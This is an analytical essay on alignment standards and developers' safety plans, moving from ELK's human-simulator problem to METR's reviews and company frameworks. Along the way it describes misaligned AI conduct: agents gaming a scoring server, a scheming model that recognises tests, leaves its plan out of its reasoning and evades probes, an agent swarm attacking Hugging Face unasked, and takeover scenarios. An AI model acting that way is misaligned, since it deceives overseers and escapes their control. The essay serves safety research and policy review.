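The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A person picks a plan whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place. But a thief could take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor's internal state might represent the theft even though the person would see only a video of the diamond.

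An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label the cases they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match their labels. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it.
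- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

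Nobody can tell the reporters apart in the first two rows. They differ in the third, where the label is wrong. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a faked picture fools them in ten. The translator disagrees with those ten labels and scores 99.9%, while the simulator scores 100%, so training favours the simulator. If the developer somehow removed all ten cases, the two would tie. Hiring forensic experts as labellers would reduce the number of such errors, but a simulator could then learn to predict what the experts believe.

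*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training an AI only on questions whose answers the questioner knows rewards it equally for telling the truth and for saying what the questioner thinks is true. The same is true of training a reporter to read the internal state of the model that wrote the billing program. The reporter's labels come from programs that reviewers can judge, but the developer wants to use it on programs that reviewers can't judge.

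*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference more exactly using Bayes nets, diagrams of how facts make other facts more or less likely. The predictor has one net and the person has another. A direct translator maps the predictor's hidden facts, including the diamond's location, onto the person's. A human simulator translates only the observations, then uses the person's net to infer the rest. ARC worried that a search for any mapping that fits would find the simulator.

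### Attempts to tell them apart

A builder might penalise complicated reporters, expecting simulating a person to be more complicated than reading off a fact. The breaker can answer that a very capable predictor may describe the world in concepts with no simple human counterpart. Translating those concepts could be far more complicated than simulating one person, so the penalty would select the wrong reporter.

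ARC ran a contest for better ideas, and one honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds with identical predicted videos, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can give different ones. The builder could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the hidden facts change. This uses the one known difference between the two, but a reporter can be sensitive to hidden facts without being honest about them. For example, it could simulate a person with one extra camera, who would notice this hack but miss one that also fooled the extra camera.

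The judging also exposed a weakness in the worst-case standard. It too depends on human judgement, because experts can disagree about whether a failure is plausible. ARC acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. A strategy may survive only because the breaker did not think of a plausible way for it to fail. Rejections are more reliable, since other people can check a specific story about what goes wrong.

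ARC's later work has looked for formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does, partly so that a developer could notice when a reassuring answer has an unusual cause. Others have studied the problem experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project by EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, describes the most common way to learn what a model believes as some variation on asking it, which doesn't help if the answer comes from a human simulator. The experiments on unsupervised elicitation pursue much the same goal, but none of this work has solved the problem.

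### The case for relying on experiments

Someone who prefers the empirical standard can point out that the worst-case standard rules out nearly everything, including methods that work. A breaker in 2020 could have described a dozen ways for RLHF to produce a dangerous chatbot. Most of them didn't happen, and a developer that had held out for a strategy with no such failure story would still not have one.

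Theory has also been a poor guide to the details. Researchers predicted in general terms that models would game their graders, but Anthropic's researchers foresaw none of the ways their nine research agents gamed the scoring server. Obfuscated arguments first appeared in debate experiments. DeepMind's critic models learned to object to everything, and a word limit partly fixed this. Researchers could respond to each of these failures because they had seen it happen.

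Experiments can also show how much a theoretical worry matters. OpenAI's weak-to-strong study tested something very close to the human simulator, since a strong model could score well by predicting its supervisor's mistakes. The strong models did this to some extent, but larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, a result that building and breaking could not have revealed.

The standard is hard to apply, though, while nobody agrees on what "well enough" means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra finds companies' claims too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove.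 She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions instead of trusting the investigators' judgement. Cotra also co-authored the vault report, and the two positions are largely compatible, since a shortage of good evidence is a problem under either standard.

### When the first failure is too late

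Learning from failure works only if people notice the failure and can recover from it. Bowkis and colleagues observe that science corrects its mistakes fairly well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify. Alignment is worse off than psychology because the decisive test may be releasing a dangerous model.

When work is too hard for people to evaluate, a good record no longer shows whether the alignment method works. If reviewers can't recognise a bad billing program, the company's log will record few programs as bad whether the method works or not. If a program leaks customers' records, someone may eventually find them for sale and trace the leak, and the company can then repair the program. But a successor model with a hidden goal might leave nothing to trace, and the company might have no chance to repair it.

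High stakes also require more data than a developer can collect. By the rule that 300 clean results support a failure rate below about 1%, a developer would need 30,000 to support a rate below one in 10,000 and three million to support one below one in a million. Someone would also have to be able to tell that each result is clean. A developer that wants very high confidence will therefore have to get most of it from understanding why the method works.

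### Ten studies that share an assumption

A developer could try to reach high confidence by combining studies. Suppose ten studies look for scheming in a new model and find nothing, and each would have had a 20% chance of missing it. If they are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that none of them would detect anything if it were. The chance becomes

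0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.05

which is nearly 500,000 times higher. If the developer began with a 10% suspicion that the model was scheming, and the studies never raise false alarms, the independent results would reduce it to about one in 90 million. With the shared assumption, it falls only to about one in 180.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI agent writes ten papers that each suggest its successor isn't scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a trained model acts as one of the many characters it learned to imitate. Careful review of each paper wouldn't fix this shared dependence, since it can exist even if none of them contains a mistake. It is a different problem from the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues also expect in AI research.

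An eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would leave the figure at 5%, while one that didn't, with the same 20% miss rate, would cut it to 1%. A reviewer should therefore care much more about how the studies differ than how many there are, and spend the most time on whatever they have in common.

Finding what the studies have in common is hard. Some links are obvious, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others are less so. The same model may have written both papers, and the same people may have approved them. Checking the studies two at a time isn't enough. For example, three tests might each miss half of all scheming models, with the third missing exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of them would look independent, yet all three would miss together 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. The links can also change suddenly. If a new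 model learns to influence its own training, every study that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues mention several partial remedies. Safety engineers already draw networks that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with a probability for each. These would help with the links people know about. An agent could pick out a few key papers to leave less to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. They also suggest having an agent produce a small set of new studies that captures what a large collection found, and scoring the set by how well another agent can predict the collection's conclusions from it. People could read the smaller set properly, but if a false assumption runs through the whole collection, a faithful summary will reproduce it.

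A breaker would instead assess the ten studies by asking what the world would look like if the assumption were false. One plausible answer casts doubt on all ten at once, so worst-case reasoning is useful even to someone who would never adopt it as the standard for acceptance.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A recent review shows how the empirical standard works on a real company's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through eight main claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

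- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

The combined strength of the four depends on how independent they are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence, and so is part of the experience with earlier models, because Anthropic learned about those partly through tests too. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent evidence about Claude.

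The outside review came in October from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training.

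They were much more critical of the argument itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting an alignment method. That is reasonable for models incapable of catastrophic damage, because ruling out a catastrophe doesn't require showing that they are aligned. But this reasoning will no longer hold as models become more capable, and none of it applies to a superhuman system.

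Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's check. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

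With fuller access, METR reached a mixed verdict on another part of the same risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. A reviewer can therefore agree with a company about the overall risk and disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. The two reviews cover different dangers, so they don't show what better access would have changed in October.

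METR's earlier reviews raised related doubts. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) also accepted that the risk was low partly because the models' capabilities were limited, and thought some of the company's conclusions might be overconfident. In March, reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. For a year, the case for low risk has relied heavily on models' limited capabilities, while models have become far more capable.

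### Mixing the standards

A developer doesn't have to choose one standard for everything. It can use worst-case analysis to find possible failures and experiments to estimate how likely they are:

1. People who didn't design the method describe every plausible way they can think of for it to fail.
2. The developer changes the method to remove as many of these failures as it can.
3. For each one that remains, researchers create cases with known answers in which it could happen, and measure how often it does.
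4. Failures that no experiment could reveal stay on a published list and limit what the developer may use the method for.

To test the reporter that reads the billing model's internal state, researchers could collect 100 programs with leaks that reviewers missed and specialists later found. They would train the reporter on the reviewers' mistaken labels, along with many correct ones, and then test it on similar leaks in other programs. A pure human simulator would label nearly all of those programs secure. If the reporter flagged 70 out of 100, it would be doing more than simulating the reviewers, and the developer could estimate how often it still fails. Leaks that no specialist can find would remain on the list.

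A single argument can also rely on theory for some parts and experiment for others. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee depends on a stability condition, and researchers can test how often real arguments meet that condition, even though they can't test the guarantee directly on questions nobody can answer.

Another mixture applies a stricter standard as the possible damage grows:

| Decision | If the method fails | Reasonable standard |
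|---|---|---|
| Let the model draft billing code that engineers test before release | Engineers lose a few days | Good results in ordinary tests |
| Let it change code that handles customers' records | Serious harm, which the company can probably discover and repair | Measured limits on every failure anyone has described, from tests that outsiders run |
| Let it help train a more capable successor with little supervision | Possibly permanent harm that nobody notices in time | No plausible failure left that would be both undetectable and irreversible |

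This arrangement seems the most sensible because it allows trial and error wherever errors are survivable. But a developer could easily abuse it by dividing a dangerous project into many harmless-looking tasks and applying the lenient standard to each. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the row, based on what the model could do with all its access if it were trying to cause harm.

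Developers will object that the rule amounts to a ban because no method passes the bottom row, and for now they are probably right. The rule would still let a developer proceed despite a describable failure if the developer showed that people would catch it in time, which is easier than showing that the failure can't happen. Relaxing the rule further means accepting some chance of permanent harm on behalf of everyone else, and a company shouldn't make that decision alone.

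### What each method could pass

No candidate fully meets the worst-case standard for aligning a superhuman model, but they fall short in different ways:

| Method | Against the worst-case standard | Against the empirical standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI critique or ordinary debate | Fails, because a debater can hide an error where neither side can find it | Could pass for code and maths somewhat beyond the judges' own ability |
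| Prover-estimator debate | Comes closer, but the proof assumes stable arguments and sound human judgement at the end | Developers first need a way to train a good estimator |
| Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard training | Fails, because the model may learn what its supervisors believe | Mixed results, all on tasks with an answer key |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Fails, because the model may settle on the wrong concept | Fails for now, since the results haven't held up well |
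| Probes and other readings of internal activity | Fails, because a model may represent a lie in a form the detector never learned | Could pass as a detector of particular failures, with measured miss rates |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Fails, because a model can leave its plan out | Could pass for now, for plans too complicated to work out unwritten |
| Formal proof | Very nearly passes for the exact statement proved | Could pass wherever people can audit the statement |
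| Automated alignment research | Depends on the method that judges its results | Could pass for narrow tasks with a reliable score |

Combining methods can help under the worst-case standard too, but only if no single story defeats all of them. A breaker should therefore attack layered safeguards such as Bowman's bumpers all at once. In one story that is already easy to tell, a scheming model recognises tests, keeps its plan out of its written reasoning and represents its lies in a way that the probes never learned to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements make the part about written reasoning more plausible than it was a year ago. Researchers can still only guess how a natural schemer would represent its lies, so a developer that wanted to rule out this story would probably have to start with that question.

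## Checking published safety plans against the requirement

Developers have published safety policies, research agendas, risk reports and essays by their chief executives. A reviewer can ask the same four questions about all of them. Does the developer name an alignment method for AI whose work people can't judge? Up to what level of capability is the method meant to work? What evidence supports it? What will the developer do if it fails? The answers are usually scattered across several documents, so a reviewer can easily mistake a policy on pausing, or a promise of outside audits, for an alignment method.

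### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It grades nine developers in six areas, one of which is existential safety, meaning how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One indicator in that area covers strategy, and it asks for a lot:

- **Alignment and control:** a detailed technical plan that is "highly likely to solve" the core problems very soon, evidence that the company could detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping, and a procedure for handling serious warning signs.
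- **The arrival of human-level AI:** clear criteria for halting development, and cyber defences that could withstand a hostile state.
- **What happens afterwards:** how the company would govern such AI, prevent insiders from using it to seize power, and share the benefits if it caused mass unemployment.

This standard requires a method that is highly likely to solve alignment, and nobody has one. A developer could therefore fall short even after naming a promising method, publishing its failure rate and promising to stop if the rate rose.

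Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. The Index reports "no explicit strategy" for ensuring control or alignment even at the top three, which outscored the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. It also found that none of the nine had published a numerical limit on the chance that alignment or control would fail. David Krueger, one of the panel's seven experts, told the Future of Life Institute that the lack of progress towards credible plans was "scandalous".

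The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything the companies published in the autumn. The institute also campaigns on the issue. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and elsewhere in the Index it gives companies credit for endorsing the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The panel set the grades, but the institute's staff chose the indicators and gathered the evidence. The institute's list of what each company has published is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it against the documents.

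"No explicit strategy" also covers both companies that have named no method and companies that have named one that falls short of a full strategy. Google DeepMind is in the second group.

### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), the agenda of DeepMind's safety researchers, proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first tries to produce an aligned model through robust training and "amplified oversight", DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, which includes debate. In case this fails, the second uses monitoring and access controls to limit the damage a misaligned model can do. For the billing program, a critic would look for flaws in the code during training, and the company would separately restrict what the model could do with customers' records.

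The agenda is unusually clear about the level of AI it covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, this is roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is well below superintelligence. If 200,000 people can do a job, about 2,000 of them would still do it better than the AI. Those people could judge most of its individual outputs, though probably not all the work that thousands of copies produced.

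A single general level is also a poor guide to when the method will be needed. AI agents have solved mathematical problems that no human expert had solved, but agents working on open-ended research have produced papers that reviewers clearly rejected. A plan that gave a separate range for each kind of task would be much easier to check.

DeepMind has real evidence for one of its methods, but its debate-training experiment used only maths problems with known answers.

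The agenda would bring everything together in safety cases, which could argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm, or that safeguards would catch it if it tried. Neither argument depends on the alignment method working, which is sensible while the method is unproven. But safeguards can only catch misbehaviour that a person or another AI recognises. If the billing program's flaw is too subtle for the reviewers, the monitor may miss it too.

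DeepMind has a fairly specific method but says much less about when it would stop if its methods failed, which is the weakest part of its plan. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the second version, it said only that its response might involve a pause. The Future of Life Institute found no such commitment in version 3.0 or in the current version 3.1, from April 2026.

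Rohin Shah expects that some of DeepMind's methods could extend to superintelligence. He may be right, but no one has yet tested them that far.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's plan is spread over a Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2, April 2026), a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists goals for better safeguards, and risk reports that the company promises every three to six months. It is harder for the company to quietly drop a roadmap goal because, according to the Future of Life Institute, each risk report has to disclose any missed goals.

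Interpretability comes closest to a named method. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei set a goal of having tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". The date is useful, but it is unclear what would count as missing the goal, because "most" could leave out the most important problems. A panellist for the Index made a similar objection and added that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. Anthropic researchers have also proposed layered safeguards in *Putting up Bumpers*, but these are meant for early human-level systems.

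Anthropic makes a more concrete promise about monitoring. Once its models can automate research in key areas, it will aim to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the published constitution describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this arrangement has a weakness, because AI systems will do "much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment", and very capable ones may be able to deceive people and obscure the evidence. When one AI has written the billing program and another reads the logs, a complete record of edits won't help if both miss the same kinds of problem.

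The policy's fallback has become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally. The company now says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, so taking strong measures alone could be counterproductive. This has some merit, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But the commitment lapses when competitors are close behind, which is probably when a company would be most tempted to rely on a method it hadn't tested properly.

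In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. Two things had changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

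1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

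These steps could give researchers time to find an alignment method and let outsiders see whether it works, but none of them is itself an alignment method. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible because researchers can now study gaming and evasion in models that do these things. But extra time only helps if the research succeeds, so the plan also needs a way to tell whether it has.

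In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

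That is a fallback, but it depends on the company changing its mind. If reviewers can no longer recognise bad work, they are unlikely to see anything that would persuade the company to do so. *Core Views* had the same weakness. A commitment to stop after a failed test would cover fewer cases, but outsiders could tell when it applied.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's position as "the operational excellence theory of alignment", the view that a developer can reduce the risks to an acceptable level by doing everything well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and strongly agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further.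 But he considers the safety standard that Anthropic wants competitors to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, setting an example doesn't justify racing to the front, because racing also pushes competitors to go faster.

His criticism is strong when applied to superhuman AI. A company could staff every review, keep every log and meet every deadline, and still approve the flawed billing program because none of its staff could recognise the flaw. But Amodei doesn't rely only on good management. He also expects developers to find better ways to shape a model's behaviour and look inside it. So the two disagree partly about whether those methods will be good enough in time, and only test results can settle that.

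### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin using them, and adds protections against misuse after release. The strongest models no longer have live internet access during training, and they continually test their own containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

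Containment has a big advantage beyond the limit of human evaluation, because it only requires the model to stay inside the sandbox and nobody has to judge whether its work is good. But developers build these models to use their output. When a customer installs the billing program, its security flaw leaves the sandbox too.

OpenAI relies heavily on written reasoning to check the work itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model from its most capable class, which reads their full conversations, chains of thought and tool use. The monitor alerts the company when an action seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or with security policy. This method is specific and already in use, but OpenAI expects such monitoring to get harder as models improve.

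OpenAI has also long hoped that AI will help to solve alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reflects on the challenge of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his main points in a commentary of the same name. Pachocki expects AI to start improving itself within a few years, thinks nobody is prepared, and notes that research has been heading towards both self-improvement and automated alignment researchers. As a fallback, he says, OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but it can't solve the problem without international coordination.

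The written commitment is more conditional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. The company promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet its standard for that level. However, its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

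OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is stronger evidence than a promise would be that the company will sometimes stop, but in this case staff could see what had gone wrong. They might not get a comparable warning if a model gave subtly wrong advice about whether its successor was safe.

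On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A low enough limit could replace a named method, because developers would never build AI whose work people couldn't judge. But superintelligence by definition outperforms the best experts at nearly all tasks, so people probably couldn't judge the work of even a limited version. Developers would still need a method for AI within the limit, and a way to measure when a model was about to exceed it.

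OpenAI is fairly open about how much is missing. When it proposed structured safety documentation for training runs, it acknowledged that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says more bluntly that he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he gave a much higher figure, but for a scenario in which development continues as fast as possible.

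Christiano also cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. That would leave little time to develop and test a method that isn't already well advanced. He now serves on the board committee that oversees safety and wants outsiders to judge every developer "by externally verifiable behavior and results". A named method with a published test would give outsiders something to verify.

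### Meta and the other developers

Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. It also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including being honest, accepting shutdown and not seeking power coercively, and to report how well the models follow it. These are reasonable goals, but a description of good behaviour doesn't explain how to produce it. Tests of this behaviour will also be less informative when the people running them can't tell whether a model is being honest.

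Meta's new framework has a weaker fallback than the old one, which required the company to stop at the most dangerous level of capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has replaced that instruction with "Develop with Mitigations".

xAI's framework from August 2025 sets numerical thresholds for a few critical risks and promises to shut a system down completely until the company has a more targeted response. The Index's panel objected that no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has an internal strategy but hasn't published it, and that many uncertainties remain about the solutions. The Future of Life Institute found no public strategy for existential risk at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

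A developer some way behind the leaders could reasonably plan to copy a method once others have tested it. It would still have to name the method and commit to staying below the capability level that requires such a method until that testing is done.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

People outside the companies have tried to write better plans. One of the most detailed is the AI 2040 alignment roadmap by Ryan Greenblatt and a co-author, who call it a very rough draft. They consider several situations, and the one they call Plan C is fairly close to what a careful company might face. It leads its competitors by somewhere between one and twelve months, and its leaders are willing to accept very costly safety measures, such as slowing down for several months. The plan has four phases:

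1. **Preparation** lasts until AI roughly triples the pace at which research labour gets done. Models aren't yet capable enough to threaten humanity directly.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when scheming becomes a serious concern. The company tries to keep its AIs under control while getting as much useful safety work from them as it can.
3. **Pause** means that the company stops making its AIs generally more capable and spends most of its lead on safety.
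4. **Post-handoff** begins when the company defers fully to its AIs.

The pause normally starts when AIs reach the minimum capability for handing over, which means they can automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, perhaps after some further training in narrow skills. AIs can meet this threshold without being trustworthy, so the company uses the pause to make them trustworthy enough and hands over only if it succeeds.

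The timing of the pause involves a trade-off, because more capable AIs get more safety research done each month but are harder to control. Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that going beyond the threshold would speed up the research much. People would have to hold the smarter AIs back until they understood the work well enough to trust it. The limit of human evaluation would therefore slow down safety research as well as make it less reliable.

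The roadmap covers capability and fallback more usefully than most of the developers' documents do. It ties the pause to a defined threshold and discusses what to do if handing over looks too dangerous. One option is for the company to stop, let its competitors overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that others might use. Another is to create digital copies of human brains, which could work at AI speed. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs and an enormous budget, and it describes the option as almost hopeless under Plan C.

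The roadmap leaves the hardest part of finding an alignment method to the AIs. People have to make the first AIs trustworthy, and those AIs then have to work out how to align much more capable successors. In one hoped-for outcome, they find a solution that adds so little burden that competitors adopt it too. Other plans for automated alignment research have the same gap, although Greenblatt and his co-author openly acknowledge it.

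They also write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because a company with such a short lead can't do enough safety work. This is a judgement about one set of assumptions and doesn't come from a calculation. They expect real companies to do worse than the plan, by passing the thresholds too quickly and drifting into a handover that nobody chose. A company would find it very hard to publish a prediction like this about its own plan, but its reviewers ought to know whether its researchers believe that takeover is the most likely outcome.

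### Missing methods and unproven ones

| Plan | Method for work people can't judge | Range | Evidence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Scalable oversight, including debate, with monitoring behind it | AI at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Experiments on tasks with known answers | The current framework no longer commits to a pause |
| Anthropic | Interpretability, as a way to detect problems | A target date of 2027, for "most" problems | Tests on models with planted goals | Delay while it has a significant lead; stop if it concludes that safe AI is impossible |
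| OpenAI | Monitoring of written reasoning, with containment behind it | Likely to shrink as models improve | In use on internal coding agents | Halt at the "Critical" level, with room to adjust if competitors don't match its safeguards |
| Meta | The Index found none | None | None | Continue with mitigations |
| xAI | The Index found none | None | None | Shut down the affected system |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | The Index found none | None | None | None |
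| Z.ai | None published; it reports an internal strategy | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| AI 2040 roadmap | Make the first AIs trustworthy, then have them align their successors | People manage the work up to the minimum capability for handing over | Mostly judgement | Pause at that threshold, or let competitors overtake |

The top three developers have each named a method that a reviewer can examine, but the evidence for each method doesn't come close to covering superhuman AI. A reviewer should return a plan that names no method and ask for one. When a plan names an unproven method, as these three do, the reviewer should ask for a test and for a limit on what the developer may do until the method passes.

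Treating the two problems alike would also discourage developers from being specific. Critics can point to known weaknesses in debate if a company names it as its alignment method, but they have little to criticize in a promise of "responsible development". If both companies are judged to have "no explicit strategy", the vague one is exposed to less criticism. DeepMind's grade for existential safety was slightly lower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although its agenda is the most specific about methods. A separate mark for naming a method would reward companies for being specific.

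Some of the gaps in the table would be easy to fill. DeepMind could restore its promise to pause and tie it to debate, for instance by stopping when its critics no longer find flaws better than its judges do. OpenAI could publish the hardest problem that each new model solves without written reasoning, along with the level at which it will stop trusting a clean transcript. Anthropic could list the problems that its tools must detect by 2027 and explain what it will do if they can't. These changes don't require a scientific breakthrough, and they would make it much easier for outsiders to tell when a company had broken a commitment. Meta would first have to choose a method.
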